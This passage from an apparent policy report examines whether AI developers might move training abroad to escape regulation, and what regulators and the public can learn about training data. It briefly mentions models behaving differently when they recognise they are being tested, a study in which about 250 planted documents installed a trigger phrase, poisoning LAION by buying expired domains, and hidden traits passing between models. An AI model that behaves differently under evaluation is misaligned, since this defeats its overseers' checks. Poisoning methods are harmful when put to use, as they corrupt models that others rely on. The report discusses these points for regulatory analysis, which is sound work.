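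*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes four possible outcomes among countries. Each country may keep its own rules and tolerate some evasion. Governments may harmonise their laws. One big market may set the standard for everyone, as when Apple changed its chargers worldwide after an EU rule. Or countries may insist on their own rules whatever the consequences, and companies then have to build separate products. Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last outcome, with cooperation where it is worthwhile, and suggest that countries with similar interests may form clubs.

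They describe the Trump administration's executive order of January 2025, which dropped several of the previous government's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the United States. In copyright, by contrast, OpenAI and Sag describe the United States as the country that would lose training. Lax safety rules could draw a European developer to the United States in the same year that lenient copyright law drew an American one to Japan.

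American states have since moved the other way. A proposal in Congress to bar them from regulating AI for ten years, which Lancieri and colleagues took as a sign of the trend, failed in the Senate in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois then passed very similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues still see a patchwork. New York's governor did bargain the state's bill down most of the way to California's text, but Illinois then put audits back in.

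New York's AI law applies to a company as long as New Yorkers use its models, even if the company registers in another state. Other states therefore gain nothing by offering laxer AI rules, unlike with corporate law, where a company can leave Delaware's rules by registering in Nevada.

The saving from laxer safety law is also small at present. California's fine is at most $1 million for each violation, which a company with Anthropic's recent revenue takes in about every eight minutes. Writing frameworks and reports costs too little to justify building a cluster abroad. None of these laws makes a developer wait for government approval before it releases a model. If a country introduced a licence that could delay a release by six months, developers would gain far more by leaving. Even then, a developer that left would have to give up that country's customers to avoid the licence, unless it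 covered only training done there.

Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies will persuade governments to converge on weak rules. This seems a more serious danger than relocation, since Delaware and Germany loosened their company law without a mass departure of companies.

### How far port inspection is a model

Inspecting models when they enter a market would work better for safety than for copyright. An inspector can't tell from a model's weights which copyright opt-outs its developer ignored, but can test whether the model helps with dangerous tasks without knowing where it was trained. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers to do this but needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

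Testing a model is still less reliable than inspecting a fire door. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and the inspector may fail to bring out some of its abilities. A model is also easier to replace. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. Port inspectors deal with a similar problem by rating the company that manages a ship as well as the ship. AI regulators could likewise rate developers, and test every new model from a developer more closely after a serious incident.

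Port inspectors also enforce a common standard, but no treaty sets one for the safety of frontier models. If the EU withdrew a model from its market, Japan would have no duty to follow. The closest things to a shared standard are the common wording of the three state laws and the EU's voluntary code. The testing institutes would bring one closer if they agreed on what to test and agreed to accept one another's results.

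The Illinois audits resemble inspections by the classification societies that certify ships, and they have the same weakness, because the company being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. The version of the Illinois bill before signing bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The Paris MoU ranks classification societies, and a state could also do something similar by publishing which auditors had approved developers that later had serious incidents.

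Port inspection doesn't work for ships that never call at a port, and regulating models when they enter a market likewise doesn't work for a model that stays inside the company. Such a model can still harm outsiders. Only a government with power over the developer's offices and staff can supervise it properly, so California's rules on internal use matter more than one would guess from their small fines. A developer that moves only its pretraining stays within California's reach. If its researchers moved to Osaka with the chips, Japan's government would be best placed to ask for the quarterly summaries, but Japan's 2025 law doesn't require them.

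## What a move would do to knowledge of training data

A San Francisco developer that trained in Osaka would keep most of its safety duties, because those depend on the company and its customers. It is less certain that outsiders could still find out what it had trained on. They learn this from summaries of training data that the EU and California make developers publish, from records that courts order developers to hand over in lawsuits, and from researchers who examine public datasets or test the finished models.

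### Why provenance matters beyond payment

Copyright owners want to know where training data came from so that they can claim payment, but others need to know too, because someone can plant text on the web to change how a model behaves. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion. A developer that discovers such a fault has to trace the documents to their source and warn anyone else who trained on them.

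How to interpret test results also depends on what the model was trained on. If the questions and answers of a biology exam have leaked into the training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised them. Some developers filter dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of their data, but outsiders mostly have to trust that they do.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the minimum a developer would have to disclose for each purpose. The table compares some of their answers with the current rules.

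| What somebody wants to know | What they would need | What the EU and California require |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on my book, or on personal data about me? | A lookup that answers yes or no for a given text | No lookup |
| Were the test questions in the data? | The same lookup | No lookup |
| Does the data represent the population fairly? | A large random sample, or all of the data | General descriptions |
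| Did the developer have licences? | Licensing records | A statement of whether it licensed any data |

A lookup would not settle everything, because somebody would need access to the data to check that the answers were true.

### Summaries that developers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model offered in the EU, including models with free, downloadable weights, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for the names of large public datasets and of the provider's crawlers, and a list of the top 10 percent of websites by the amount of data they supplied. For licensed data, a provider only has to say that it has licences and whether they cover text,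 pictures or something else.

If a developer scraped a million websites, the list would name the 100,000 that supplied the most data, and a photographer's own site would almost certainly not be among them. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell owners on request whether they used a particular site.

Few developers complied until the Commission could fine them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026, none from a major developer. They scored these on 242 measures. The group behind the study, at Trinity College Dublin, has kept grading new ones. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* covered 80 summaries and named 46 models that should have had one but apparently didn't.

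OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. It gives categories, such as "legal and government resources", where the template asks for a list of websites. OpenAI ticked "Other" when asked whether it had licensed data from copyright owners, although the template offers only yes and no. No developer had named the sites it crawled when the EU's enforcement powers began in August, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

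Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a summary of training data for any generative AI system that Californians can use. The law lists 12 topics for the summary to cover but sets no format. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI's California summary gives about 2018 as the start of its data collection. Its European summary dates the start of crawling for Astra to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The two dates may refer to different things (the earlier one could include pages that someone else crawled, for example), but outsiders cannot check.

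Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that the state is forcing it to speak. California answers that the summaries are ordinary product information, and a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later. The law sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

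Both duties would still apply after a move, because they depend on where people can use the model. In August the Dublin researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries too, although Tencent had excluded the EU from some of its earlier licences. The EU's AI Office can also demand records that the public never sees. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

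Neither the EU's template nor California's list of topics includes where the developer trained the model. If a developer moved its training to Japan, its summaries would not show the move.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Before an American trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents, including damaging ones. This process, called *discovery*, has revealed far more about pirated books in training data than any summary has.

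Two lawsuits revealed details about pirated books that neither Meta nor Anthropic had announced. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs obtained internal messages about downloading books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. According to one memo, Meta's AI team got approval to use the site after the question went up to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. In *Bartz*, which ended in the $1.5 billion settlement, the evidence showed that Anthropic's seven million pirated copies came from Books3, a collection that circulated among AI researchers (nearly 200,000), Library Genesis (at least five million) and Pirate Library Mirror (at least two million).

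Discovery has limits even in the United States. In a suit by authors against OpenAI, a court let the plaintiffs inspect training data, but Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. Developers' disclosures may also be incomplete. Meta told another group of copyright owners that it had trained on nine magazine issues over a 17-year period, and the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Developers can also delete data before anyone sues. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, about a year before authors first sued it. A settlement, like Anthropic's, usually ends discovery.

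Most of this source would disappear if training moved to a permissive country. An American judge can demand records held in Osaka only if they are relevant to a claim the judge can hear. If all the copying took place in Japan, an American author would probably have no claim over the training. She could still sue over what the model produced for American users, or over copies the developer made before it left, and discovery would cover those claims.

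Japan has no equivalent of American discovery. A party there generally has to identify the document it wants, and the court then decides whether the other side must produce it. An author who doesn't know which datasets a developer used will struggle to identify the file that lists them. Singapore and Israel inherited the English practice of making parties disclose documents, though Singapore narrowed it in 2022. But in all three countries a copyright owner needs a plausible claim first, and seldom has one where the law allows the copying.

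A copyright owner with a good claim abroad can still turn to an American federal court, which may order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. For example, an illustrator suing a developer in Tokyo for finetuning a model to imitate her pictures could ask a court in San Francisco for the developer's records. The court could refuse, and this route works only while the developer keeps people or offices in the United States.

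### Testing datasets and models from outside

Outside researchers can audit a dataset only if its makers publish it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the German non-profit LAION, contained links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. Any developer that had trained on the original could then check its own copy.

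The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Despite IBM's score, the Dublin researchers couldn't find EU summaries for four of its recent models.

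People can also test a model directly. The owner of a website could hide a unique nonsense phrase in her pages and later check whether a model assigns it a suspiciously high probability. She has to add the phrase before a crawler copies the pages, and the developer may remove it when cleaning the data. Without such a phrase, the tests are weak. A model can memorize text that nobody gets it to repeat, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models produced, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

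Moving training to another country would not hinder audits and tests, because anyone can examine a public dataset or a finished model from anywhere. Private datasets are closed to auditors wherever training takes place.

### How the record gets lost along the way

The pictures used to train Stable Diffusion passed through several organisations. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, collected the web pages. LAION, in Germany, picked out the links to pictures and their captions. Stability AI, in London, paid for the training. The original page might give the photographer's name and the website's terms of use, but the link and caption usually include neither.

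The pictures at the links can change. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone could have replaced 0.01 percent of the pictures in an earlier LAION dataset by buying expired web addresses for about $60. Two developers who name the same dataset may therefore have trained on different pictures if they downloaded them at different times.

Research exceptions add another gap. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that LAION's copying of a photographer's picture counted as scientific research, even though companies could use the dataset commercially. LAION, a non-profit, gave the dataset away. The court of appeal also ruled for LAION, in the December 2025 decision on machine-readable opt-outs. Owners can't opt out of the EU's research exception, so a researcher doesn't need to record which owners have tried to. A company that later trains on the dataset does have to respect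 opt-outs if it copies in the EU, but it can't find them in the dataset.

The EU's template deals with this only in part. The list of websites covers pages the developer crawled or had crawled on its behalf. For a public dataset that someone else compiled, the developer gives a name and a link. Common Crawl, for example, comes in dated versions, and the Dublin researchers found that most developers don't say which they used. A developer that buys a private dataset from a third party has to name it only if the dataset's use is already publicly known. Otherwise, the developer describes it in general terms.

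If an independent supplier in Tokyo crawled the web under Japanese law and sold the data to a developer in California, the developer's European summary of its training data might describe millions of websites as multilingual web text from a private source. Moving data collection abroad is easier than moving training, and it could remove more information from the public record.

Training data is even harder to trace when it includes another model's output. In its Astra summary, OpenAI says that it generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with "third-party models" that it doesn't name. Anyone who traces the training data of those models will eventually reach a model released before August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for such models.

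This also lets lenient law affect models trained in strict countries. A developer in London could train on text written by a model from Osaka. The developer might never hold a copy of the novels that the Osaka model learned from, so a search of its dataset would not find them. Hidden traits can also pass between models in this way. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had started from the same base model.

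### Whether legal safety makes developers more open

The case for permissive countries is that a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits has less reason to hide its sources. Meta's record supports this. Meta listed Books3 among the training data in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and authors cited the paper when they sued that July. When Llama 2 came out later that month, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Shen and colleagues think developers may rationally accept a small penalty for disclosing too little rather than invite copyright claims by disclosing everything. OpenAI has also told California legislators that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright owners whether their works are in a dataset, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

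Permissive law can also help auditors directly. Singapore's exception lets a developer give copies to someone else to verify the results of its analysis, which Britain's research exception doesn't allow.

But fear of lawsuits can't explain all the secrecy. OpenAI published the mix of data behind GPT-3 in 2020 but did not do so for GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before authors first sued it. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the secrecy to competition, and OpenAI itself cited competition and safety. xAI argues similarly in its California case that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals what to collect. A developer in Osaka has the same rivals, and so the same reason for secrecy. Both motives were probably at work, since lawsuits over AI training had already begun by early 2023. Even for GPT-3, OpenAI had identified two of its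 sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", and books were probably the most sensitive item under either motive.

Japan and Singapore have open developers. LLM-jp, a project led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, publishes its training text with its models. Singapore's SEA-LION team listed the data sources for its first models, which it trained from scratch. For recent versions, which build on other companies' models, the team can document only the data it added.

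Both projects receive public money, and similar projects under stricter laws are just as open. The summaries for Switzerland's Apertus and the models of OpenLLM France are among the best graded in the Dublin list. The highest marks went to Pleias, a French company that trains on public-domain and openly licensed text. Israel's Bria, which also did well, licenses the pictures it trains on and sells customers the assurance that they are legal. These developers can disclose safely because of the data they chose, and their countries' copyright laws seem to have made little difference.

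The Dublin list includes no Japanese or Singaporean companies, either among the published summaries or among the missing ones, so it can't show whether commercial developers in those countries disclose more than American ones.

A developer that sells worldwide would also remain exposed to lawsuits. If it trained lawfully in Osaka and then admitted to using a pirate library, it would give copyright owners in Germany and the United States evidence for claims over the model's output. Only a developer with no customers in strict countries could admit this safely, but the EU's and California's duties to publish a summary of training data would not apply to it either, so any disclosure would be voluntary, as LLM-jp's is.
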